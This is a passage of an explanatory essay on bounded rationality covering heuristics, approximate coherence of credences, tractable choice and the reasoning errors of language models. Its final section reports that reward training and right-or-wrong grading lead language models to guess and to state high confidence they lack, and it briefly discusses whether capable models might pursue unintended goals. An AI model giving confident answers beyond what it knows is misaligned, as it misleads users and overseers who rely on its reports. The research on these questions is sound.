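Here r² is the strength of the real pattern and σ² is the noise. If r² = 4, σ² = 1 and there are 100 weights, the error is 2 + 1 = 3 with 50 data points and 0.4 + 9 = 9.4 with 90. Someone with 90 data points would therefore do better to throw 40 of them away. This happens only because the method fits every point exactly, however noisy it is. By Good's theorem, an agent who conditioned on the same data would never expect to do worse by having more of it.

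*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces these effects in simple linear models and attributes them to soft inductive biases, which favour some solutions without ruling out the rest. The driver's blend has such a bias because it favours the map, but enough drives can outweigh it. *Deep learning* (2021) offers the working hypothesis that the training algorithm supplies the bias in neural networks.

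### Does ignoring information help?

A simple rule can help an agent whose only alternative is to trust her data too much, but not one who can give the data the right weight, even if that weight is small. The strong claim that people would gain nothing from more complex strategies, even effortless ones, is therefore wrong as a general rule.

Parpart and colleagues leave open whether the brain can carry out the intermediate methods. If it can't, heuristics are useful partly because they save computation, as in the earlier sections. If it can, people who seem to use take-the-best may be using all the cues but giving most of them little weight.

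Simple rules may have another advantage when the world changes. Todd and Gigerenzer argue that the most important cues tend to stay important while minor ones come and go, so a rule that uses only the most important cues should keep working for longer. Random splits of the same 50 cities can't test this, because both halves describe the cities at the same time. The investment studies are a better test, because each portfolio was tested on later months than those used to calculate it.

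## Should a limited agent try to come close to the ideal?

Take-the-best and equal division often work well, though they look nothing like an ideal agent's calculations. This is awkward for the common view that everyone should try to approximate the ideal standards even though no one can meet them. On this view, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, better reasoners come closer to the ideal, so an adult who checks many of her beliefs for consistency is more rational than a child who checks few. The philosopher Lyle Zynda compared coherence to the specification for a cylindrical machine part. No lathe makes a perfect cylinder, but a machinist can still use the specification to judge which of two parts is better.

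The comparison assumes that coming close to the ideal brings most of the benefit of reaching it. This is usually true of cylinders but less clearly true of credences and preferences.

### Becoming more coherent

Take again the agent from the accuracy argument, with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A. Here are some changes she could make:

| Credence in A | Credence in not-A | Score if A is true | Score if A is false |
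|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 1.53 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

Moving both credences towards 0.5 improves her score whatever the truth is, even if she stops halfway. If she lowers each by 0.1t, her score is

(0.4 + 0.1t)² + (0.6 − 0.1t)² = 0.52 − 0.04t + 0.02t²

which falls steadily as t goes from 0 to 1. Credences of 1 and 0 are also coherent, but they score 2 if A is false. Credences of 0.9 and 0.15 are nearly coherent, since they add up to 1.05, but they too score badly if A is false.

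Glauber De Bona and the philosopher Julia Staffel proved in 2017 that if an incoherent agent moves straight towards the nearest coherent credences, every step makes her less incoherent, and more accurate in every possible case. The theorem covers the Brier score and similar measures, as long as she measures nearness in a way that matches the score. For the Brier score, this means squared distance. Here that distance is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, which is also exactly how much her score improves if she adopts those nearest coherent credences.

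An improvement of 0.02 may not be worth much effort. Suppose she spends the time gathering new evidence instead, and ends up with a credence of 0.9 in one of the claims and 0.3 in the other. Her credences still add up to 1.2, so she is as incoherent as before. But if the evidence favours the true claim nine times in ten, her expected score is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 1.30 = 0.22. Cherniak made a similar point about consistency, and proposed that a rational agent need only remove some of her inconsistencies some of the time. This may be too lenient, since someone who removed only a few inconsistencies once a week would qualify.

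### Safe changes and good changes

Now suppose she knows that A has a 60% chance of being true. Her evidence supports credences of 0.6 and 0.4, which have an expected score of 0.48, compared with 0.50 for the nearest coherent credences. Moving to 0.6 and 0.4 is the better choice on her evidence, although she risks scoring 0.72 if A is false.

The safe route can also lead her to act worse. If someone offers her a bet that costs 0.55 and returns 1 if A is true, her credence of 0.6 in A leads her to accept, which gains her 0.05 on average. Once she has lowered this credence to 0.5, she refuses. (The lower credence in not-A would also stop her from overpaying for bets on not-A, so the overall effect depends on which bets she meets.)

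Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, uses a similar case against part of Staffel's argument for approximating coherence. Staffel argues that the safe route is good for action as well as accuracy, because it reduces how much a bookmaker can take from the agent. Konek replies that conspiracy theorists and expert forecasters may both be immune to Dutch Books, although the forecasters' credences guide action much better. He proposes measuring practical value by how well credences guide choices instead. If this measure is similar enough to the measure of accuracy, some way of approximating coherence is sure to improve both accuracy and practical value.

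Staffel presents her theory as a way to evaluate credences, not as advice. She accepts that how people should change their credences depends on their evidence and on whether the effort is worthwhile.

### How incoherent is she?

We need a measure to say that one agent is closer to coherence than another. *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) bases its measure on the Dutch Book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. An agent with credence 0.6 in both a claim and its negation is sure to lose 0.20 on two bets with stakes of 1 each. Doubling the stakes would double her loss without making her credences any less coherent, so the paper divides the loss by the size of the bets.

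There are several ways to do this. Dividing by the total stakes gives 0.20/2 = 0.1, and dividing by the largest stake gives 0.2. Dividing by the sum of the most she could lose on each bet, 0.6 + 0.6, gives about 0.17.

The choice matters more when she has several flaws. Suppose she also has credences of 0.6 in B and 0.6 in not-B, where B is unrelated to A. Her sure loss doubles to 0.40. The total stakes also double, so the first measure stays at 0.1. The largest stake is still 1, so the second measure rises to 0.4. Someone who wants to know how incoherent she is overall would presumably want the second pair to count. In *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, Staffel (2015) compares the available measures for this purpose and recommends one based on Dutch Books and a matching measure of distance.

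A ranking of agents by incoherence may also be unstable. In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic describes two agents with incoherent credences about a coin's bias, who watch the same toss and both update by Bayes' theorem. The agent who was less incoherent before the toss remains so if the coin lands heads, but becomes the more incoherent of the two if it lands tails. Babic objects that neither agent has done anything wrong in the meantime, so a coin toss shouldn't change our view of which is more rational.

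This assumes that incoherent agents should update in the same way as coherent ones. In *Updating Incoherent Credences*, De Bona and Staffel (2021) point out that conditioning is not defined for incoherent starting credences, and extend a betting argument to work out what makes an updating plan good.

### The second best

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a general theory of the second best. If something prevents us from meeting one condition of an optimum, meeting the other conditions may make things worse. For example, breaking up a monopoly normally benefits the public by increasing output. But if the industry pollutes and the government can't tax the pollution, the extra output may do more harm than good.

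The same thing can happen to credences. Suppose again that A has a 60% chance of being true, but that the agent can't shake her credence of 0.6 in not-A. To be coherent, she would have to lower her credence in A to 0.4. Her score would then be 0.72 if A is true and 0.32 if it is false, so her expected score would be

0.6 × 0.72 + 0.4 × 0.32 = 0.56

If she stays incoherent, she scores 0.52. Coherence makes her less accurate on average here because she can achieve it only by changing a good credence to fit a bad one.

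Coming closer to the credences that her evidence supports, by contrast, always improves her expected accuracy, because her expected Brier score is 0.48 plus the squared distance of her credences from 0.6 and 0.4. The squared distance is 0.04 for the incoherent credences and 0.08 for the coherent ones. If accuracy is all she wants, she should get as close to the supported credences as she can. But this advice is much harder to follow than "be more coherent", because she has to know what her evidence supports.

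### When coherent preferences are a bad bargain

Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, proves a related result about the preferences of an agent who makes many choices at once, such as an investor with dozens of assets. Her choices are coherent if they maximise the expectation of some continuous utility function, even if that function doesn't represent what she really wants. The choices are tractable if an algorithm can make them in polynomial time.

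Suppose a foundation funds 100 teams looking for a vaccine, and cares only whether at least one team succeeds. Each team can try a shared approach, which has a 2% chance of working, or an approach of its own, which has a 0.9% chance. At most one of the 101 approaches works. If the foundation considers each team separately, it puts all of them on the shared approach and has a 2% chance of a vaccine. The best plan puts one team on the shared approach and the other 99 on their own approaches, for a chance of 2% + 99 × 0.9% = 91.1%.

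The best plan is obvious here, but finding it is NP-hard in general. We can turn any 3-SAT problem into a problem like this one if we now allow several approaches to work at once. Each condition becomes an equally likely state of the world, and each statement becomes a team whose two approaches represent "true" and "false". An approach works in a state if its truth value meets that state's condition. The chance of a vaccine is then the share of conditions that the plan meets, so a foundation that always found the best plan could solve 3-SAT.

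Camara's first theorem is about symmetric agents, who don't care which of their decisions produced which result. If P ≠ NP, a symmetric agent whose choices are both coherent and tractable must have a utility function of the form

u(x) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)

She therefore chooses as if she considered each decision separately. If an investor of this kind cares only about her total income, she must be neutral about risk. Psychologists have found that people often consider decisions one at a time, a habit called narrow bracketing.

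Agents who aren't symmetric have more freedom. In Camara's example, a consumer decides where to live and whether to buy sunscreen and a winter coat. She can plan her purchases for each possible location and then compare locations, because the sunscreen and the coat affect each other only through the location. To generalise this, we link two decisions unless the utility function splits into one part that ignores the first decision and another that ignores the second. We then merge linked decisions to form as many groups as possible, with every pair of groups linked. The number of groups is the Hadwiger number, and a utility function is Hadwiger separable if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions.

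The foundation could use a simpler rule: go through the teams in order and give each one the approach that adds most to the chance of success so far. The first team gets the shared approach. Giving it to another team would add nothing, so every other team gets its own approach, which is the best plan. The rule isn't always optimal, but it always achieves at least half of the best possible chance of success. At each step, the approach that the best plan gives the team would have added no more than the one the rule picked. Switching to the best plan therefore can't add more than the rule has already achieved.

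According to Camara's fourth theorem, for many goals no agent whose choices are both coherent and tractable can guarantee any positive fraction of the best payoff, while tractable rules that violate the expected utility axioms can guarantee at least half of it. In the example, considering each team separately achieves about 2% of the best chance. If there are 1,000 teams and each approach is a tenth as likely to work, it achieves about 0.2%.

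The theorems depend on different assumptions:

| Theorem | Result | Assumption | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coherent, tractable and symmetric agents treat each decision separately | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| 2 | Coherent and tractable agents have Hadwiger separable utility | Non-uniform Exponential Time Hypothesis | Loses its support |
| 3 | Hadwiger separable utility is tractable to maximise | None | Stands |
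| 4 | For many goals, coherent and tractable agents can't guarantee any fraction of the best payoff | NP ⊄ P/poly | Stands |

The non-uniform hypothesis says that 3-SAT takes exponential time even if a different program can be used for each input size. The algorithms that refuted the ordinary hypothesis refute this one too, because a single fast program works for every size. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara mentions the hypothesis with both the second and third theorems, but the third doesn't need it because it describes a method that works. The refutation removes the support for the claim that tractability ends exactly where the Hadwiger number outgrows the logarithm.

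One objection is that these are worst-case results. Camara replies with the example of an algorithm that takes a minute on 99% of problems and a year on the rest. A sensible agent would stop it after a minute and settle for a worse option in the remaining 1%. But her choices would then violate the axioms, which require the best choice every time. On this view, the objection is a reason to question the definition of rationality rather than the demand for tractability.

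The violations may be hard to detect. Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman showed in 2011 that if any utility function can explain a finite record of a consumer's purchases, a tractable one can too. Their result is about ordinary shopping rather than choice under risk, so it doesn't contradict Camara's theorems.

The fourth theorem weakens the usual argument for the axioms, which is that an agent who violates them will sometimes do worse by her own standards. That is a good reason for an ideal agent to obey them, but the foundation could obey them only by giving up nearly all of its chance of a vaccine.

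### Does "ought" imply "can"?

Some philosophers think that unreachable ideals don't apply to us. If a ten-ton truck has pinned a man, a passer-by has no duty to lift it, because she can't. Paul Thagard similarly held that principles for reasoning shouldn't demand more than human psychology allows. If "ought" implies "can", no one is obliged to be logically omniscient.

Richard Feldman and Earl Conee argued in 1985 that standards for belief can exceed what people can do. Suppose a mother has overwhelming evidence that her son committed a crime but can't bring herself to assess it. It still seems she ought to believe he is guilty. The example is convincing about what her evidence supports. But other people could draw the conclusion that she can't, so it is less clear that the example extends to standards no human could meet.

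Jennifer Carr defends the study of ideal standards for belief in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022). She argues that "ought" depends on a ranking of possibilities and on which circumstances we hold fixed. Suppose Kerry's library books are due at 6:00. She ought to return them by then. But given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true because they use the same ranking but only the second holds her location fixed. Carr thinks that ideal and non-ideal standards for belief also share a ranking, and that only the non-ideal ones hold our mental limits fixed.

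This fits the agent with the stubborn credence. If we rank her options by expected score, she ought to have credences of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in not-A. But given that she can't change her credence in not-A, she ought to have 0.6 in both. Carr also accepts that getting closer to the ideal may not always be an improvement.

She nevertheless thinks that only the ideal standard is independent of convention and context. We excuse people for having limited memories but not for overestimating how well they drive, although both are common human limitations. She doubts that there is a principled way to decide which limitations to excuse.

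Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, proposes drawing the line between limits that excuse and limits that don't at cognitive architecture, the parts of a mind that stay the same over time and across tasks. A person's working memory capacity is part of her architecture, but having forgotten her partner's birthday is not. Overconfidence about driving doesn't count as an excuse either, because the same architecture could have produced a more accurate belief. He admits that the line may not be perfectly sharp, but neither is the line between culpable and innocent ignorance, which most philosophers accept.

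The proposal resembles Russell and Subramanian's choice to hold the hardware fixed and judge the program, and it answers Carr's challenge fairly well.

Thorstad also leans towards the stronger view that there is only one kind of rationality, which always takes limits into account. We don't recognise a special sense in which people ought to lift ten-ton trucks, so he sees little reason to recognise one in which they ought to be logically omniscient. *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) makes the more modest reply to Carr that we need to check whether the results of ideal theory still hold for agents who fall short of the ideal.

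### States and standards

Thorstad distinguishes two meanings of "ideal". One is a state of perfection, such as having considered everything one remembers before making a judgment. The other is a standard for comparing an agent's options, such as expected accuracy or expected utility. The driver who chooses between a bridge and a tunnel by imagining a single journey is about as far from considering everything as she could be. But if her time is valuable enough, imagining one journey may still be her best option.

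The failures of approximation in this section all come from trying to get closer to an ideal. The stubborn agent does worse when she makes her credences coherent, and the foundation does worse when it makes its choices look like an expected utility maximiser's. Both do better if they compare their options directly, the agent by expected score and the foundation by the chance of a vaccine.

But Carr is right that we still need ideal theory to make these comparisons. We could tell that 0.6 and 0.6 were better than 0.4 and 0.6 only because we knew the chance of A and used it to calculate an expected score. An agent who doesn't know such chances has to estimate them with the same limited mind, and may rank her options wrongly.

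## How far does limited computation explain the reasoning errors of language models?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have limited computation, which researchers can measure and vary. This makes it easier to test whether a shortage of computation causes an error in a model than in a person, whose thinking is hard to observe. But models learn from text people wrote, so they can also pick up a human error without having the limit that caused it in people.

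### How a language model spends computation

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers of arithmetic. This takes about two operations for each parameter in use (the parameters are the numbers set in training), plus an amount that grows with the length of the text. A model using 10 billion parameters therefore performs at least 20 billion operations per token, whether it is completing "2 + 2 =" or answering an olympiad problem.

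The fixed number of layers also limits how many steps the model can carry out in sequence before it produces a token. The model can carry out more steps by writing out its reasoning, because the result of each written step becomes input to the next. If the same model writes 5,000 tokens before it answers, it performs at least 100 trillion operations. Models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer are called reasoning models. *Think Fast* (2026) found that the more reasoning tokens OpenAI's o3-mini used on a question, the less likely models were to answer it correctly without written reasoning (rank correlation of about −0.7).

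Developers now let users adjust this extra computation through a setting. *Exstill* (2026) reports that raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many tokens.

Reasoning also uses memory, because the model stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written. Li, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Garbage Collection*, trained a model to delete parts of this store as it reasoned, rewarding it only for correct answers. When the store's peak size was cut by a factor of 2.4, the model solved 49.6% of problems on an arithmetic puzzle, compared with 21.2% for the best rival deletion method. Some errors under a tight memory limit therefore come from keeping the wrong intermediate results, and training can reduce these errors without adding memory.

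### A test for the cause of an error

Longer reasoning should make an error less common if the error comes from limited computation, but it may not help if the model learned the error from its training text or if the wording of the question triggers it. For example, a model that gets the product of two six-digit numbers wrong in a single step may get it right when it writes out the working. A model that has read a misquotation far more often than the original may still repeat it after 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

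DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's error rate on the eight benchmarks fell from 32.9% at the lower setting to 23.7% at the higher one, so by this test, more computation could prevent at least a quarter of the errors it made at the lower setting. Still more computation might prevent the remaining errors, or they might have another cause.

The test is better at showing what would fix an error than what caused it. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave models puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a colony doubles in size every day and reaches a certain size after 60 days, when did it reach half that size? The answer is after 59 days, but many people say 30. The smallest early models mostly gave irrelevant or confused answers, larger ones gave the tempting answer, and ChatGPT largely avoided it. The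 tempting answer may well have come from patterns in human text, but a model can still correct it by working through the doubling.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) found in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* that several models of the time, like people, applied a logical rule more reliably when it was about a realistic situation than when it was arbitrary. The logic was the same in both versions, so the number of logical steps can't explain the difference.

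### Errors that longer reasoning removes

Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, define a model's "rational value risk" as

E[utility of the rational strategy's answers] − E[utility of the model's answers]

One experiment limited three small models to different lengths of reasoning, from none to 2,048 tokens. On school-level word problems, the risk fell from 0.858 to 0.123 for Tülu-3-8B, from 0.876 to 0.196 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.738 to 0.088 for Qwen2.5-7B. Most of Tülu's improvement came in the first 256 tokens. So more computation could prevent most of the errors these models made without reasoning.

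The risk stayed high on competition mathematics even at 2,048 tokens. This is only weak evidence that more computation wouldn't help, because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 4,600 to 11,400 tokens per answer on a recent contest of this kind. Qian and He report a risk of 0.431 for GPT-5.5 on competition problems, but they varied the reasoning length only for the three small models, so the cause of GPT-5.5's errors can't be inferred from this figure.

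The measure probably does not capture irrationality. Formally, the rational strategy uses the best possible parameters for the same network, which is close to bounded optimality. But in the experiments on mathematics and code, Qian and He give the rational strategy a perfect score, so the "risk" is the share of wrong answers. A model that lacks the knowledge or computing power to solve a problem then counts as irrational for failing. For open-ended conversation, their stand-in for the rational strategy is a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One of the models they tested scored slightly higher than this stand-in when it judged the answers itself.

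### Does reasoning length follow difficulty?

A model that uses computation well should reason for longer when a problem requires it. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, used 3,000 logic problems to test whether models do this. Each problem listed 3 to 16 variables that could be on or off, and a series of trials showing which were on and what the outcome was. Two of the variables determined the outcome by a known rule, such as "both must be on", and the model had to find the pair.

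One way to find the pair of variables that determines the outcome is to check each pair against all the trials. Another is to go through the trials and eliminate the pairs that each trial rules out. With 16 variables there are 120 possible pairs. If a trial with a positive outcome has eight variables on, and the rule is that both variables in the pair must be on, only 28 pairs remain after that trial. If the rule is that exactly one must be on, 64 remain, so elimination is slower.

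The researchers tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-Thinking, and two related models without the same training in reasoning. The models mostly checked pairs when there were few variables and shifted towards elimination when there were more. For the "exactly one" rule and its opposite, the DeepSeek models shifted less and the Qwen models hardly at all. Responses got longer in proportion to the number of variables and trials. The reasoning models stayed close to perfect accuracy, while a model that had to answer directly failed almost immediately as the problems grew.

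The direct answers are a clear example of errors from limited computation. The shift in method is weaker evidence that the models were resource-rational. The number of possible pairs and the number of trials only weakly predicted which method a model used (a pseudo R² of 0.16), and Hu and colleagues didn't measure whether a model would have used more tokens or made more mistakes with the other method.

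De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote more reasoning on problems that took people longer. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, give the correlation as 0.57 on average when comparing problems within a task, and 0.97 when comparing the averages of seven tasks.

Critics replied that the length of the reasoning might reflect a habit of wordiness. Vankov and colleagues pointed to long reasoning about questions as simple as "2 + 2 = ?". Hu and Wang tested this objection by giving two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, easier and harder arithmetic problems, such as sums without and with carrying, at three effort settings. The harder problems led to longer reasoning in 47 of 48 comparisons, which a general habit of wordiness wouldn't explain.

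The evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a similar match for inferring the best explanation of some facts, after controlling for question length. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match on a task with made-up words, although o4-mini used more tokens on the items that took people longer.

Even a perfect correlation between reasoning length and problem difficulty wouldn't show that a model stops at the right time. A model that used ten times as many tokens as it needed on every problem would still use more on harder ones.

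Hu and Wang's results also affect how experimenters should test an error's cause. On arithmetic, the GPT-OSS models wrote about the same amount at low and high effort, so the effort setting seems to work as an upper limit that the models often don't reach. If errors remain after an experimenter raises such a limit, the model may not have reasoned any longer, so the experimenter has to count tokens as well as errors.

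### Too much and too little reasoning

*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning accounted for a median of 94.7% of the cost of running reasoning models on a range of benchmarks. Higher effort often produced only small gains in accuracy, and long reasoning was wasteful on tasks such as looking up a fact or formatting text.

Training may encourage language models to reason at length about easy questions, even though doing so has little value. If developers reward only correct answers, an extra thousand tokens carries no penalty, and even a small chance of catching a mistake raises the expected reward. A user who pays for the tokens would also weigh that chance against their cost.

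The opposite mistake, stopping too early, is clearest when several problems share one budget. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models sets of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning. Each set had three easy problems, two medium and one hard, in random order and without labels. The budget was either 20% or 80% of what the model normally used on such sets. It limited tokens in one version and actions in the other, where models could run code.

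The researchers also ran each problem separately at several budgets, five times each. From these runs they calculated the division of the shared budget that would have produced the most correct answers. This is a version of the knapsack problem described earlier, with budgets as weights and expected correct answers as values. The table shows some of the results for mathematics with the tight 20% budget:

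| Model | Version | Correct out of six | Best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Tokens | 2.34 | 3.94 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Tokens | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Actions | 4.48 | 5.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Actions | 4.46 | 4.46 |

Across six models and all conditions, the best division did better than the model in 71 of 72 comparisons. In the token version, it gave 1.16 more correct answers on average. Having to read six problems at once explained little of this gap, since two of the models lost only about one percentage point on average when they were shown all six but had to solve only one.

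With the tight budget, models often missed a problem because they had used the budget on others. This was the main cause of 95% of Hy-3's misses and 59% of Claude Opus 4.8's. In the token version, the first problem took 21% to 53% of the output, depending on the model. An equal share would have been 17%, and the problems were in random order. With the looser budget, the most common cause of misses for four of the six models was stopping after partial progress on a problem that the model had solved when given it alone.

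In one run, another DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-V4-Chat, was allowed ten actions to solve six programming problems. It used all ten to write and repair a program for one problem, but the program still failed, and it never opened the other five problems. It had solved four of those five when it attempted them separately, with two actions each.

Ten people read every run and recorded when a model changed its strategy in response to new information. In the version with actions, four models did so in 38.5% to 63.4% of runs, and GPT-5.5 and Hy-3 never did. The researchers also counted how often a change was sensible given the remaining budget, the likely gain or the difficulty. Across both versions, only DeepSeek-V4-Pro made a sensible change in more than half of its runs.

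These rates may be underestimates for some models, because the readers needed explicit evidence in the text and the researchers ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with their reasoning mode switched off. GPT-5.5 also did well without any recorded change of strategy, solving 4.72 abstract problems out of a possible 5.24 with the looser action budget.

The best division of the budget depends on success rates that no model knows when it starts. A fairer comparison is with a fixed rule that a model could follow. When Wang and colleagues made three models try every problem once before returning to any, all three solved more programming problems with the same tight budget. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, went from 2.60 to 4.10. But the rule lowered the mathematics scores of two of the models, perhaps because a brief attempt at a proof reveals less than a failed program does.

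The programming result shows that these models had enough computation to produce more correct answers but allocated it poorly. In terms of bounded optimality, a better program was available for the same amount of computation. Some errors that disappear with more computation therefore come from poor allocation, and a better allocation rule could prevent them without extra computation.

### Systematic and random errors

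When a model's answers to a question vary between attempts, taking the most common answer can remove errors that a single attempt would contain. Qian and He found that increasing the number of attempts from 2 to 32 on a set of mathematics problems reduced the error rate from 33.3% to 18.2% for Tülu-3-8B and from 45.1% to 21.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. This method can't help when the model's most common answer is wrong, so the errors that remain are mostly systematic.

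In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) applied the bias-variance decomposition to repeated attempts at the same question. They define "error-incoherence" as the share of a model's error that comes from variance. This term is unrelated to the coherence of credences or preferences. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, error-incoherence was higher when the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

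Longer reasoning might just be a sign of harder questions, so the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were more random. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* objects that a long argument can make more of a question's answers look plausible than a short one can. If so, the pattern could come from the questions rather than the models.

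When the researchers instead raised the models' reasoning budgets, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Longer reasoning was linked to more random errors in their data, but this is not evidence that giving a model more time makes its errors more random.

The claim about model size is weaker. Hägele and colleagues report that larger models are sometimes more incoherent, mainly on the hardest questions and in an artificial optimisation task. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, replies that incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew in most of the experiments. He also objects that incoherence is measured as a share of a model's error, so a model that makes almost no errors can score as highly incoherent.

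A simple case shows how much this matters. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one with probability q. Its expected Brier score, summed over both answers, divides into a systematic part and a random part:

2(1 − q) = 2(1 − q)² + 2q(1 − q)

The random part of the error divided by the total error is q. If the model improves from 60% to 90% correct on this question, its error-incoherence also rises from 60% to 90%, although its random error falls from 0.48 to 0.18.

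A reply on the paper's behalf acknowledged that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for AI safety. The revised paper uses the narrower term. Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors, still expects simple measurements like these to predict the failures of future systems better than thought experiments do. But the main experiments used questions with known right answers, so they provide little evidence about whether a more capable model would consistently pursue a goal its developers didn't intend.

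Averaging the probabilities from several attempts by o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts and left the bias unchanged. Spending more computation on repeated attempts can therefore reduce random errors, which are like those of an agent who decides from one sample. Reducing systematic errors requires longer reasoning, better information or different training.

### Do reasoning models have human biases?

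*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) used 30 short scenarios to test language models for six human biases, including anchoring, framing and loss aversion. It compared reasoning models from four families with similar non-reasoning models, and limited reasoning to 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. Only anchoring went in the human direction, and it was strong. Raising the token limit didn't reduce it. A one-line instruction to restate the anchor before answering reduced it in all five anchoring scenarios, although with so few scenarios the effect wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.057).

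If models anchored because they stopped adjusting too soon, as one explanation of human anchoring suggests, more reasoning should have reduced the effect. The result suggests instead that anchoring comes from how models respond to a number in the question. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Owusu and Feldman that fits this explanation. They found that confident models could resist an anchor even when they were wrong, and that models with low confidence were easily swayed even when they were accurate. However, the test with a higher reasoning limit used only five scenarios, and the higher limit may not have made the models reason for longer.

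A model can also anchor on its own reasoning, since everything it writes becomes input for what it writes next. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' values distort their numerical estimates, found that longer reasoning was associated with less bias in Claude Opus 4.7 on eight of nine questions. But the researchers warn against concluding that the extra reasoning reduced the bias, and suggest that models may anchor on their first estimate.

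More reasoning does seem to reduce another human-like tendency, to choose whatever option the setting favours. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (2026), Cherep, Maes and Singh gave 14 models a game that people had already played. Players could pay to reveal prizes in a table before choosing a basket. People chose a basket 88% of the time when it was the default and 51% of the time when it wasn't. Several older models, including GPT-4o, always chose the default. GPT-5 chose it 99% of the time at its minimal effort setting, but at medium effort it did so less often than people.

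The game also sometimes suggested a basket at random before the player chose. People accepted 35% of these suggestions, while GPT-5 accepted 64% at minimal effort and 60% at low effort. At medium effort, GPT-5's acceptance rate no longer differed significantly from people's, but it used many more tokens.

Whether those tokens are worth using depends on the nudge. The game's defaults came from a simple rule that usually found a good basket, and nearly all the models earned at least as much as people when offered a default. Taking the default without further thought was therefore an effective heuristic that required little computation, but a player had no reason to choose a basket suggested at random.

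## Does training for reward make language models less accurate about what they know?

More computation may not fix an error that training rewarded. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They then usually have it answer many questions, score the answers using an answer key or people's ratings, and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. But a high-scoring answer isn't always an accurate account of what the model knows.

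Suppose someone asks a model for an obscure person's birthday. The model may internally represent every date as about equally likely, but still answer "7 March" and give its confidence as 95%. A model's internal representation, its answer and its stated confidence can therefore all differ, and training can change one without changing the others.

### Guessing under right-or-wrong grading

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models make things up partly because tests reward guessing. Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses L. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect a score of

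p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is above L/(1 + L):

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 30% | Expected score at 80% | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.40 | 0.60 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.80 | 0.20 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.00 | −1.00 | 90% |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, even a wild guess scores better on average than saying "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Their 2025 paper gives the penalty for a wrong answer at a 75% confidence threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.

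Factual errors begin in pretraining, before any reward training. Even if the training text contained no mistakes, a pretrained model would learn what statements about birthdays look like without learning every birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary facts like these, the model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because a large share of facts that appear once suggests that many others never appeared at all. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases, but right-or-wrong grading discourages it.

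### Does the grading explain the guessing?

Language models guess less when told that wrong answers lose points, but they still guess too often, which suggests that the lack of a penalty isn't the only reason they guess. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. When a wrong answer lost 1 point, GPT-5 scored 0.05 per question if the prompt didn't mention the scoring, and 0.18 if it did. Models also abstained more as the stated penalty rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to answer "I don't know" every time.

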